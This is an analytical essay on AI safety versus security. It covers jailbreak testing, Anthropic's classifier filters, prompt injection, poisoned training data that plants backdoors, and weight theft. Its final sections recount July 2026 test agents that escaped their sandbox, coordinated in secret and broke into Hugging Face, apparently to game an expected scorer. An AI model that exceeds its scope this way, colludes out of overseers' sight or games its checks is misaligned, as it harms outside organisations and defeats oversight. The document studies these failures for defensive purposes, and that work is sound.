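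Khlaaf is also wary of borrowing methods from cybersecurity. Threat models focus on attackers, so they are poorly suited to finding harm that a system does to others. Cybersecurity specialists use "red teaming" to mean a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a real one. AI developers use the same term for probing a model for harmful answers, which Khlaaf would rather call boundary or stress testing. She fears that the borrowed term suggests rigour the work lacks. Usage still varies. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, notes that alignment researchers seem to use "threat model" for what an international safety standard calls a hazardous event.

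Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that loose terms have had consequences. They accuse AI technologists of "safety revisionism", meaning the replacement of established safety methods with ill-defined ones to speed up military use of AI. During the Cold War, societies settled how much risk they would accept from dangerous systems, beginning with nuclear ones, and Khlaaf and Myers West want AI models in defence to meet the same thresholds. If they are right, a separate safety requirement has the advantage of bringing a standard that the companies subject to it did not write.

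Khlaaf still wants safety and security specialists to work together. She treats an attack as one kind of hazard, so a broad safety assessment can include a threat model. Tallam's hierarchy is nearly the reverse, with security as the bottom layer.

She treats bias the same way. Her sample risk assessment lists a language model whose biased output harms some groups more than others, and rates the hazard's severity as "critical" and its likelihood as between one in a thousand and one in ten. Qi and colleagues also mention bias mainly as a safety problem, though they advise risk managers to draw on fairness researchers as a distinct community. Neither paper argues for making fairness a third requirement with its own tests.

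The best support for separate requirements is Khlaaf's argument that nobody can assess a general-purpose model for every conceivable task. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and have no certificate for vehicles in general. She wants developers and their customers to define the conditions in which a system will operate, including characteristics of the people it will affect, such as age, sex, race and disability. They would also assess the risks of each use separately. An employer using a model to assess job applicants would then have to examine how it scores different groups, which a general test of the model's refusals would not show.

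### What happens when the law uses one word for both?

A duty to manage "risk" or ensure "safety" does not reliably lead companies to think about attackers. Qi and colleagues give the example of American medical devices. Manufacturers already had to follow a risk management framework, yet in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and legislation required this in 2022.

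The distinction may also affect whether victims are compensated for harm. According to Qi and colleagues, an American company that installs no guardrails could be liable when its model causes harm. If the company followed best practice and a user broke through the guardrails anyway, a court might find that the user's actions broke the causal link between the company and the harm. The company could also argue that the industry has no settled standard for stopping such attacks. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the law here is uncertain.

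Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer who works on AI governance for a large European company, makes the legal case for separate terms in *For Policy's Sake*, a post on the forum LessWrong. She distinguishes safety from security much as Qi and colleagues do, and sorts the duties in the European Union's AI Act accordingly. The Act's stated purpose, in Article 1, is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. She classes Articles 13 and 14 as safety provisions. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output, and Article 14 requires human oversight. She classes Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, as a security provision.

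Hernandez worries that regulators who treat the two ideas as one will require the wrong things. They might treat testing with hostile inputs purely as a security matter, when its purpose is to prevent injury. A company might satisfy the transparency rule with explanations of a model's output that sound plausible but don't show how the model reached it, so the person overseeing the system couldn't tell when to step in. Hernandez reports that most of the policymakers she has spoken to had never heard of mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and took alignment for "some sort of security ideal". She finds that separating the two ideas helps policy teams decide who should be accountable for what.

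Hernandez anticipates several objections, including that engineers often work on safety and security together and that rigid categories could create silos. Her own sorting shows that the line is hard to draw, since Article 15 covers accuracy and a hiring model can be inaccurate with no attacker involved. She has no machine learning background and asked technical readers to challenge the framework, but their replies were mostly about how she had written the post. The framework is therefore untested, though her point about accountability does not depend on every article fitting into one category.

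### How nuclear power keeps safety and security apart

The nuclear industry has decades of experience with separate regimes for safety and security. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy, defines nuclear safety in terms of preventing accidents and limiting their effects. Nuclear security deals with theft, sabotage and other malicious acts. Each has its own treaties and series of IAEA guidance.

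Nuclear safety and nuclear security rules grew in response to different events. Governments treated safety as a national matter until the Chernobyl accident of 1986, after which they agreed four conventions on accidents, plant safety and waste. Early security rules dealt with the theft of material that could be used in a bomb. They became much broader in response to terrorism, above all the attacks of 11 September 2001. Until then, officials had assumed that highly radioactive sources were "self-protected", because anyone who took one would risk a dangerous dose. That assumption was reasonable for accidents and ordinary thieves, but not for terrorists willing to die.

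Nuclear safety and security use different methods, which fits the account given by Qi and colleagues. For safety, the plant's operator works out which accidents the design must withstand, and the regulator reviews them. For security, the government specifies the attackers the plant must withstand, including their number, weapons and possible help from insiders, because it has intelligence that the operator lacks. IAEA's *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010), written by an advisory group of safety experts, notes that engineers often estimate the probability of accidents but find it hard to do the same for attacks. Safety also benefits from openness, since plants can learn from each other's mistakes, whereas security specialists restrict what they share.

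Many measures serve both safety and security. A containment building holds in radiation after an accident and also protects the reactor from attackers. Backup equipment, installed in case one set fails, also forces a saboteur to hit several targets. But the 2010 report describes conflicts too. Barriers that slow down intruders can delay the fire brigade or block an escape route, and guards may take up firing positions from which they could hit safety equipment. The advisory group wants safety and security specialists to settle such conflicts together by choosing whatever minimises the overall risk to the public.

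Separating safety from security also causes problems, which two advisory groups, one for each field, examined in the IAEA's 2023 *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety*. The IAEA developed safety standards through five committees and a commission, and security guidance through a single committee. The groups thought a common process would probably be more effective and use fewer resources. They also recommended a common glossary, because the two fields defined the same terms differently and this hampered cooperation, and they wanted one integrated culture instead of two. These are the groups' opinions and not necessarily the IAEA's.

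Even so, the groups did not recommend dropping the distinction. A joint task force had outlined a merger of the two series of guidance in 2009, but nobody had carried it out by 2023. The groups wrote that merging the two sets of fundamental principles "does not offer a simple solution", because security would still need its own elements, such as criminal penalties and ways of finding stolen material. The 2023 report lists Canada, Sweden, Britain and the United States as having one regulator for both safety and security, and Australia and France as having two. According to an IAEA news item, a single organisation can avoid conflicting regulations. Both reports call for formal coordination where there are two.

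Nuclear experience therefore favours separate requirements, provided that somebody is responsible for reconciling them. It is a weaker guide to fairness. Nuclear safety and nuclear security both mainly aim to prevent the same harm, exposure to radiation, so planners can weigh one against the other by asking which choice leaves the public at less risk. There is no such common measure for comparing the harm from a weapon recipe with the harm from a biased hiring score.

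### When does security work prevent more harm?

Neither Brundage nor Tallam calculated whether extra effort on security would prevent more harm than the same effort on safety or fairness. A simple formula shows what the answer depends on. Let s be the chance that somebody defeats a guardrail, h0 the rate of harm when the guardrail works, and h1 the rate when it has been defeated. Expected harm is then

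H = (1 − s)h0 + s·h1

Security work lowers s. Safety or fairness work lowers h0, the harm that occurs without a successful attack. Suppose a developer can afford to halve one of them, and that either would cost the same. Halving s reduces H by s(h1 − h0)/2, while halving h0 reduces it by (1 − s)h0/2. The first reduction is larger when s·h1 − s·h0 > h0 − s·h0. The term s·h0 cancels, which leaves

s·h1 > h0

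Security work wins exactly when the harm from successful attacks exceeds the harm the system would do if nobody attacked it.

The following numbers are illustrative. In the weapon case, let s be 2%, h0 0.1% and h1 20%. Out of 100,000 requests for dangerous information, users defeat the guardrail in 2,000 and get usable help in 400 of those. In the other 98,000, the guardrail works as designed but misjudges a few requests, so users get usable help in another 98. In total, users get usable help in 498 requests, or 0.498%. In the hiring case, suppose the model scores men 8 points higher than equally qualified women, a successful attack would widen the gap to 12 points, and the chance of a successful attack is again 2%.

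| | Weapon case: requests that yield usable help | Hiring case: expected gap in scores |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.498% | 8.08 points |
| Security work halves s | 0.299% | 8.04 points |
| Safety or fairness work halves h0 | 0.449% | 4.16 points |

Security work is clearly better in the weapon case, where s·h1 is 0.4%, four times h0. In the hiring case, s·h1 is 0.24 points and h0 is 8, so security work does almost nothing to reduce the gap, while fairness work nearly halves it. A company could face both cases with the same model, which is a good reason to set the requirements separately.

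The ranking can change as the work proceeds. In the weapon case, security loses its advantage after two halvings, when s falls to 0.5%. In the hiring case, security would come first only if attacks succeeded more than two-thirds of the time. The formula doesn't account for the difficulty of each halving, and halving s may be far harder or far easier than halving h0. It also doesn't measure whether an 8-point gap in hiring matters more than a weapon recipe.

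Its weakest part is s, because attackers adapt. If a jailbreak works on 2% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, a person who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98^50). A real attacker will probably do better by learning from each refusal. Once somebody publishes a method that works, others can copy it, and s may jump overnight without any change to the model. When the developer blocks that method, attackers look for another, so a measure that halves s this month may reduce it much less by next month. Attackers are also likely to concentrate on the guardrails that protect the most dangerous abilities, where h1 is highest.

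The value of h0 can also change, for example when a different group of people applies for the job, but a biased score does not adapt to the correction. A developer can therefore measure the gap, reduce it and measure it again with reasonable confidence. By contrast, a measured rate for s describes only the attacks that the testers tried.

Security specialists therefore prefer to ask what happens if the attack succeeds every time. Setting s to 100% makes H equal to h1. In the weapon case, harm rises from about 0.5% of requests to 20%. This fortyfold increase justifies heavy spending on security even if the measured s is low. In the hiring case, the gap rises from about 8 points to 12, so two-thirds of it exists without any attack.

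## How well do safety guardrails hold under attack?

The security-first view depends on the factual claim that a safety guardrail is worth little if attackers can get past it. In tests, many attacks fail, though assuming that every attack succeeds is a sensible way to plan for the worst. The failure rate depends largely on how the attacker reaches the model. An attacker can type hostile prompts, hide instructions in material that an agent will process, poison the training data, or obtain the weights.

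### Hostile prompts from users

A hosted model's guardrails are the refusals its developer trained into it and the filters around it. Rescorla explains that both are imperfect because prompts and answers can take any form, which makes them hard to check against a policy, and because a model may respond differently to the same prompt when given it again.

The British government's AI Security Institute works with developers to test these guardrails by having its own experts attack them. The experts look for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across a range of malicious requests. By the time the institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, they had found one for every system they had tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

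However, some systems had become much harder to break. The institute compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests related to biological weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first model's guardrails, using a weakness that was already public. The second model took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

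Two models are too few to show an industry trend, and biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas. The institute found that basic, publicly available jailbreaks worked on some other recent systems. Most other kinds of malicious request were easier to get through, and models answered some of them without a jailbreak. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the institute attributes the improvement to targeted investment by companies, not to more capable models.

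*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI tested the models under identical conditions, and the estimated costs differed by a factor of more than a hundred. It found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could both be jailbroken for less.

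The British institute's results for OpenAI's models are less reassuring. According to The Decoder, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that the institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 was launched, some within hours. OpenAI blocked those attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

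These findings are compatible with FAR.AI's. OpenAI had fixed the known weaknesses by the time it released the model. The $14,000 figure is a lower bound on the cost of an attack, and a better-funded or more skilled attacker might still succeed.

### What a stronger filter costs

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a set of written rules about what the model may and may not help with. It allows college chemistry homework, for example, but forbids help with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. Anthropic uses the rules to generate artificial examples of allowed and forbidden requests, then trains a smaller model, called a classifier, to tell them apart.

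Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports results for the first version of the classifiers, from 2025. Jailbreak attempts succeeded 86% of the time when the model had only its trained refusals, and 4.4% of the time when the classifiers were added. The classifiers increased compute use by 23.7% and caused the model to refuse a further 0.38% of harmless queries. Anthropic also invited outsiders to break the system, and they found one universal jailbreak.

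*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic then made the filter more robust while reducing the compute it needs. The first version used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output, so it could miss answers that look harmless without the question. The team replaced the pair with a single classifier that checks the answer in the context of the whole exchange. This change made the filter more robust but increased the compute needed to run it by half.

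Screening everything with a lightweight classifier first saves compute, because only what looks suspicious goes on to the more compute-intensive classifier. The first classifier can be allowed many false alarms because an alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

The final version uses an even cheaper first stage, called a linear probe. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each token it computes thousands of intermediate numbers known as activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results and a constant to get a score z. It then converts z into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

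p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Running the probe takes very little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

Training the probe was harder because it has to judge an exchange before the answer is finished, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. If two conversations open with the same innocent paragraph and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% on the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged z over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word would not trigger an alarm, and weighted the error at each position in proportion to e^z.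 With this weighting, positions that the probe scores as harmless hardly count, while a confident false alarm counts heavily.

In the finished system, the probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

Anthropic compared the versions by paying people to try to make them answer eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a serious break if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

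| Version | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious breaks | Attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

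Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the final version and found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run one of its larger models. It would refuse about 500 of every million exchanges, compared with 3,800 for the version Anthropic published in 2025.

The fall in cost is well supported, but the gain in robustness over the middle two versions is not. At the third version's rate, Anthropic would have expected 1.7 serious breaks in 198,000 attempts, and it found one in the final version. The size of the drop in refusals also depends partly on the starting version. Refusals fell by only about a third from the first row of the table, which is Anthropic's later implementation of the original design, and both middle versions refused less than the final one. The probe on its own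 also raised more false alarms on innocent scientific questions than the separate classifiers did, so working scientists may face more of the mistaken refusals.

Anthropic claims that nobody found a universal jailbreak of the final system, counting a jailbreak as universal only if it works on all eight questions. Elsewhere in the paper, Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of questions, and by that definition the one serious break seems to qualify. They also report that outside experts, using automated tools and considerable effort, found universal jailbreaks for the third version. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best defended systems.

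A jailbreak may also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues used GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, to test two jailbreaks that worked against the older classifiers. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74% right, but it got 49% under one jailbreak and 32% under the other, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The British institute's jailbreaks, however, barely reduced accuracy.

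### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

An agent that handles email or screens CVs has to process text written by strangers. Developers train models to prioritize the user's instructions, and they put markers around outside material. Neither measure is reliable, because the model still receives the instructions and the material as a single stream of text. Rescorla explains that the markers are not enough to stop the model from confusing the two.

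Researchers have demonstrated such prompt injections against Google's office software and against AI browsers from Perplexity and OpenAI. Rescorla also cites a 2025 search that found hidden instructions in 18 papers on a preprint site, telling any AI reviewer to give a favourable review. It is unclear whether the instructions worked. He bases his assessment on demonstrations like these and on a long series of published defences that other researchers later broke. He gives no overall success rate. He concludes that nobody knows how to defend robustly against prompt injection, and that there are reasons to think it may be impossible given how language models currently work.

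More capable models will not necessarily be more resistant. The British institute checked whether models with higher GPQA scores were better at resisting attacks from a public competition on agent security. The correlation was very weak (R² = 0.097), so differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance. The attacks covered many kinds of malicious request, so this is only indirect evidence about hidden instructions.

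The most useful defence is to assume that the attack will succeed and to limit the damage. Rescorla advises designers to decide what the agent may do as if the model were as malicious as possible. These limits also help when an agent goes wrong with no attacker involved, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. But they make the agent less useful, because it can't do tasks that need the tools a designer withholds.

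Limits on tools also don't stop attacks that need no extra permission. An instruction hidden in a CV to raise the applicant's score is one example, because scoring applicants is already the agent's legitimate job. Rescorla makes the same point about paper reviews. The screening company would need to check the scores separately.

### Poisoned training data

Developers take much of their training data from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can publish text that gives a model trained on it a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. The model's refusals otherwise work normally, so a developer who tests them without the trigger will find nothing wrong.

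Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the data, and trained each configuration three times. The poisoned documents were designed to create a harmless backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger.

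The measure of success was perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable, as gibberish is. A rise of 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough to raise perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker controlled a share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study, which is some 600 times as many as the attack needed.

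Besides the backdoor that produced gibberish, Souly and colleagues tested one in a safety guardrail. They further trained two existing models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The models kept refusing when the trigger was absent, and Llama did about as well as an unpoisoned copy on standard tests of ability.

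The study does not show that anyone could do this to a frontier model. A model with 13 billion parameters is small by current standards, and the guardrail experiment assumed the attacker had access to the data for the later stage of training, which developers control more closely than the web. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage survives later safety training. Anthropic says in its own account of the work that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

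Anthropic also describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents first and the developer can inspect the data and the model afterwards. Developers can filter the data, search the finished model for backdoors, or continue training on clean data. In one experiment on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that worked almost every time, then continued training on clean data alone. This weakened the backdoor slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They do not estimate the cost of any of these defences.

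Rescorla describes a simpler attack than a backdoor, in which a Russian network of websites called Pravda publishes large amounts of disinformation for AI developers to collect. He doubts any filter could remove all such material, because developers have no independent record of what is true to check it against.

### When the attacker holds the weights

Someone who has a copy of the weights does not need a jailbreak. The only guardrails that come with the copy are the model's trained refusals, and the UK AI Security Institute confirms that basic techniques remove these with few resources. Rescorla adds that a release that looks safe today may become unsafe as methods for removing refusals improve.

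The institute's experts broke the guardrails of open-weight models much faster than those of the best defended hosted models. But they took about as long with hosted models whose developers had invested less in defence, and with hosted models in less protected areas of misuse. Keeping the weights private makes strong guardrails possible, but developers still have to build them.

Removing dangerous material from the training data could protect a model even after someone else obtains its weights, because the model never learns the material and there is less to unlock. The institute reports early evidence that this can work while preserving harmless abilities, but how precise or effective it is in practice remains unclear. Someone with the weights and the right data could presumably also teach the model what was missing.

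Protecting a closed model's weights also gives only a limited time before open models reach similar capabilities. The institute's 2025 report put open models four to eight months behind closed ones, based on outside data. In July 2026, Rescorla put the historical lag for the best Chinese models, most of which are open, at six months to a year, and noted that the newest were competitive on some tasks.

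### Which routes can ordinary security close?

Ordinary cybersecurity, such as access controls, encryption and limits on outgoing data, can largely prevent the last kind of attack, weight theft, for a closed model. The security-first view is right here, because a safety guardrail does almost nothing to stop someone who has stolen the weights. Security also helps against some poisoning. It can keep intruders away from training data the developer already holds, and background checks can make it harder for an attacker to join a contractor that writes training examples. But an attacker can post poisoned documents on a public website without breaking into anything, so the developer has to detect the documents or their effects.

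Hostile prompts and hidden instructions arrive through the channels that customers are supposed to use, so even a perfectly secured data centre would not stop them from reaching the model. They exploit the model's unpredictability, and Rescorla thinks there may be theoretical reasons why nobody can remove that risk.

His overall verdict is that guardrails are "modestly effective for hosted models" and that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is not practical. "Modestly effective" is too weak for the best defended systems, at least for weapons-related requests, where a filter has cut successful attacks from 86% to 4.4% and a jailbreak that once took an expert ten minutes has come to take seven hours. It is a fair description of hosted models in general, because the effort needed to break them varies more than a hundredfold and an attacker can choose the easiest one that is capable enough.

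The second half of his verdict is more convincing because it doesn't depend on how good the filters are. Even $14,000 is a small sum for a state or an organised group, and a well-funded attacker who finds one model too expensive to break can instead pay for the computers to run an open-weight model and accept slightly worse results.

Guardrails still have considerable value against people who lack money, skill or persistence, and for restricting abilities that only the most capable closed models have. The British institute argues that strong defences on those models can delay a dangerous ability from becoming cheap and widely available, giving governments and defenders time to prepare. A guardrail that skilled attackers can beat may still be worth paying for, particularly when it adds about 1% to the cost of running the model.

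## Can a safety failure become a security failure?

In the attacks described so far, people tried to get something out of a model or alter it. But a model that can find flaws in software and does not keep to its task can itself become the attacker. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone instructing them to. The simple view of security as a foundation leaves this case out because it treats the model as something to protect.

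### What OpenAI was testing

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI says it ran the test in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet and from the company's other systems. To measure the models' full capability, it left out three safeguards that it uses in its products: filters that block dangerous cyber requests, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and an automatic reviewer that checks risky actions before they run.

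Two models took part in the attack: GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use with its full safeguards, and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, did most of the damage.

The agents escaped through a shared service on OpenAI's network that they used to obtain software packages. Many of them had no honest way to pass the test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, of which 198 have never been solved by any model, and some tasks are impossible because the flaw cannot be exploited. OpenAI also let some agents work for far longer than its products allow.

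### How 700 agents came to attack Hugging Face

The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days. They found that OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 8 July, each meant to be isolated from the rest. About 1,200 discovered they could leave messages for one another through the package service. By 13 July these agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

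The 1,200 agents were at most about 6% of those launched, and at least one agent declined to join because it judged the activity malicious. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and METR concludes that the group, though a minority, reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

OpenAI and METR disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the correct answer to any task, but expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained it. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never implemented such a check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone. The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their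 tasks, but joined it anyway.

METR's findings have limits. OpenAI set the dates the investigation could cover and had the right to redact non-public information. METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, and it says such agents are often unreliable. METR took no payment from OpenAI but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They took credentials, read some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from the first worker to administrator access across several parts of the infrastructure in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The agents also entered a customer's application on the cloud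 service Modal and a user's account on another service, which OpenAI does not name. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

### Warnings, discovery and shutdown

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. Responders traced a 27 June monitoring alert to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the package service, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cyber testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

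Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response, and says the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the significance of the messages between agents.

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unknown party and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI began investigating on 19 July after an alert about agents attacking its internal systems. A day later, it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced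 two of those credentials after the break-in. OpenAI announced the connection between its agents and the breach on 21 July.

By then OpenAI had blocked ExploitGym from running, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and sharply reduced the test environment's external connections. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it.

### Which requirement failed?

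The agents broke into Hugging Face because two separate requirements were not met. The security requirement was that the test environment contain the agents, and the safety requirement was that the agents stay within the scope of their tasks. Meeting either one would have prevented the break-in.

The two failures were also connected. OpenAI had trained its research model during weeks when agents could already reach the message board and the internet through the package service. Its review of past training found other cases in which a model gained from bypassing its restrictions. In one, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original gained access to the original and copied it, and training rewarded the result. A security weakness in a training environment can therefore teach a model to look for weaknesses, and the model may later use that skill against other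 security measures.

The incident is hard to classify under definitions based on intent. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. His colleague Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). Under Rescorla's test, which requires at least one malicious party for a security problem, the incident might count only as a safety problem. Yet OpenAI's safety failure was also a security failure for Hugging Face, which had to do everything it would have done after a criminal break-in, including replacing credentials and rebuilding machines.

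The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the public internet during cybersecurity evaluations and gained unauthorised access to three real organisations. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, written by a manager at the security company Forescout, separates incidents in which models escaped by exploiting flaws from those in which configuration errors left a route open. Anthropic's case was of the second kind, because its evaluations were misconfigured. Isolation clearly failed, but it is harder to say whether the models ignored their limits. Their instructions described a simulation, and a model told that its targets are simulated may be following its instructions when it attacks a real company.

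The UK AI Security Institute's figures give some idea of frequency. In 122 test runs, it counted 19 unsanctioned actions, spread across 10 of the runs. About 8% of the runs therefore included at least one action that the model had no permission to take. (OpenAI has said that other incidents involving the institute and the company Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face attack, according to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.)

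| Case | Isolation of the test environment (security) | The model's respect for its scope (safety) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Failed: agents got out through flaws in a shared service | Failed: agents recognised that the attack was out of scope |
| Anthropic, disclosed July 2026 | Failed: configuration errors left the internet within reach | Unclear: the instructions described a simulation |
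| UK AI Security Institute, 122 runs | Unclear: a count of actions does not show whether any got outside | Failed in 10 runs |

These were all tests, so they do not show how often agents in ordinary use would break into other people's systems. OpenAI's case combined missing safeguards, impossible tasks, very long working times and an unreleased model trained for persistence. According to OpenAI's own results, some of them preliminary, its production filters would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe, and the automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. But developers routinely remove safeguards to measure what a model can do, and the agents broke into real organisations.

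### A failure of ordinary controls

Many security practitioners see the July incident as a familiar problem. Global Security Mag published comments from several of them in September 2026. Eric Capuano of Black Hills Information Security blamed "an agent with too much access, too little scoping, and nobody watching the logs". He said every security team has seen the same failure with a human contractor, only more slowly and on a smaller scale. His remedies are well established. He and Tim Hudson of OpenSSL Corporation both want limits on permissions and outgoing connections, and full logs. Capuano would also give each agent its own identity, require a person to approve risky steps, and make somebody responsible for a tested off switch.

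Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs added that companies should hide their monitoring systems from agents. An agent that can see which actions raise an alarm may learn to avoid them, even if it is only trying to finish its task. The July agents put much of their effort into getting around the checks they expected the scorer to make.

Much of OpenAI's account supports this reading. Many test runs shared a single credential for the package service, and OpenAI's systems for reading models' written reasoning focused mainly on coding work inside the company, not on tests like these. OpenAI believes the current version of those systems would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that the company's response includes standard measures such as network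 isolation, patching and access controls. Business Standard's *Another AI open letter arrives, but this one is different* reports that OpenAI has also published an open letter on cyber defence, signed by more than 100 organisations, that lists excessive permissions and misconfigured systems among the weaknesses attackers can use.

Capuano's diagnosis is less accurate about the logs. OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts in June and early July, and staff investigated them but let the testing continue or resume. Better logs would not have changed that decision. The agents also used flaws in the package service that nobody had known about, so installing updates promptly, as is usually advised, would not have closed them. Several independent barriers might still have contained the agents, and OpenAI is now building them. Many of the practitioners quoted work for companies that sell security products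 or services, which gives them a reason to describe the problem as one that such products can solve.

### A failure of the model

OpenAI also concluded that its models' behaviour needed work, and its report has separate lessons for security and alignment. In one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure became more common as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

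Persistence made this worse. The unsolved tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe the sandbox and join in. Developers can't simply train persistence away, because an agent that gives up easily is not much use on a long job. OpenAI plans to penalise unsafe behaviour during training, test alignment in models it uses only internally, and set levels of misbehaviour at which it must step in.

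If the behaviour came from training, a stronger sandbox would not remove the cause. According to The Decoder, METR therefore wants outside investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the root causes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

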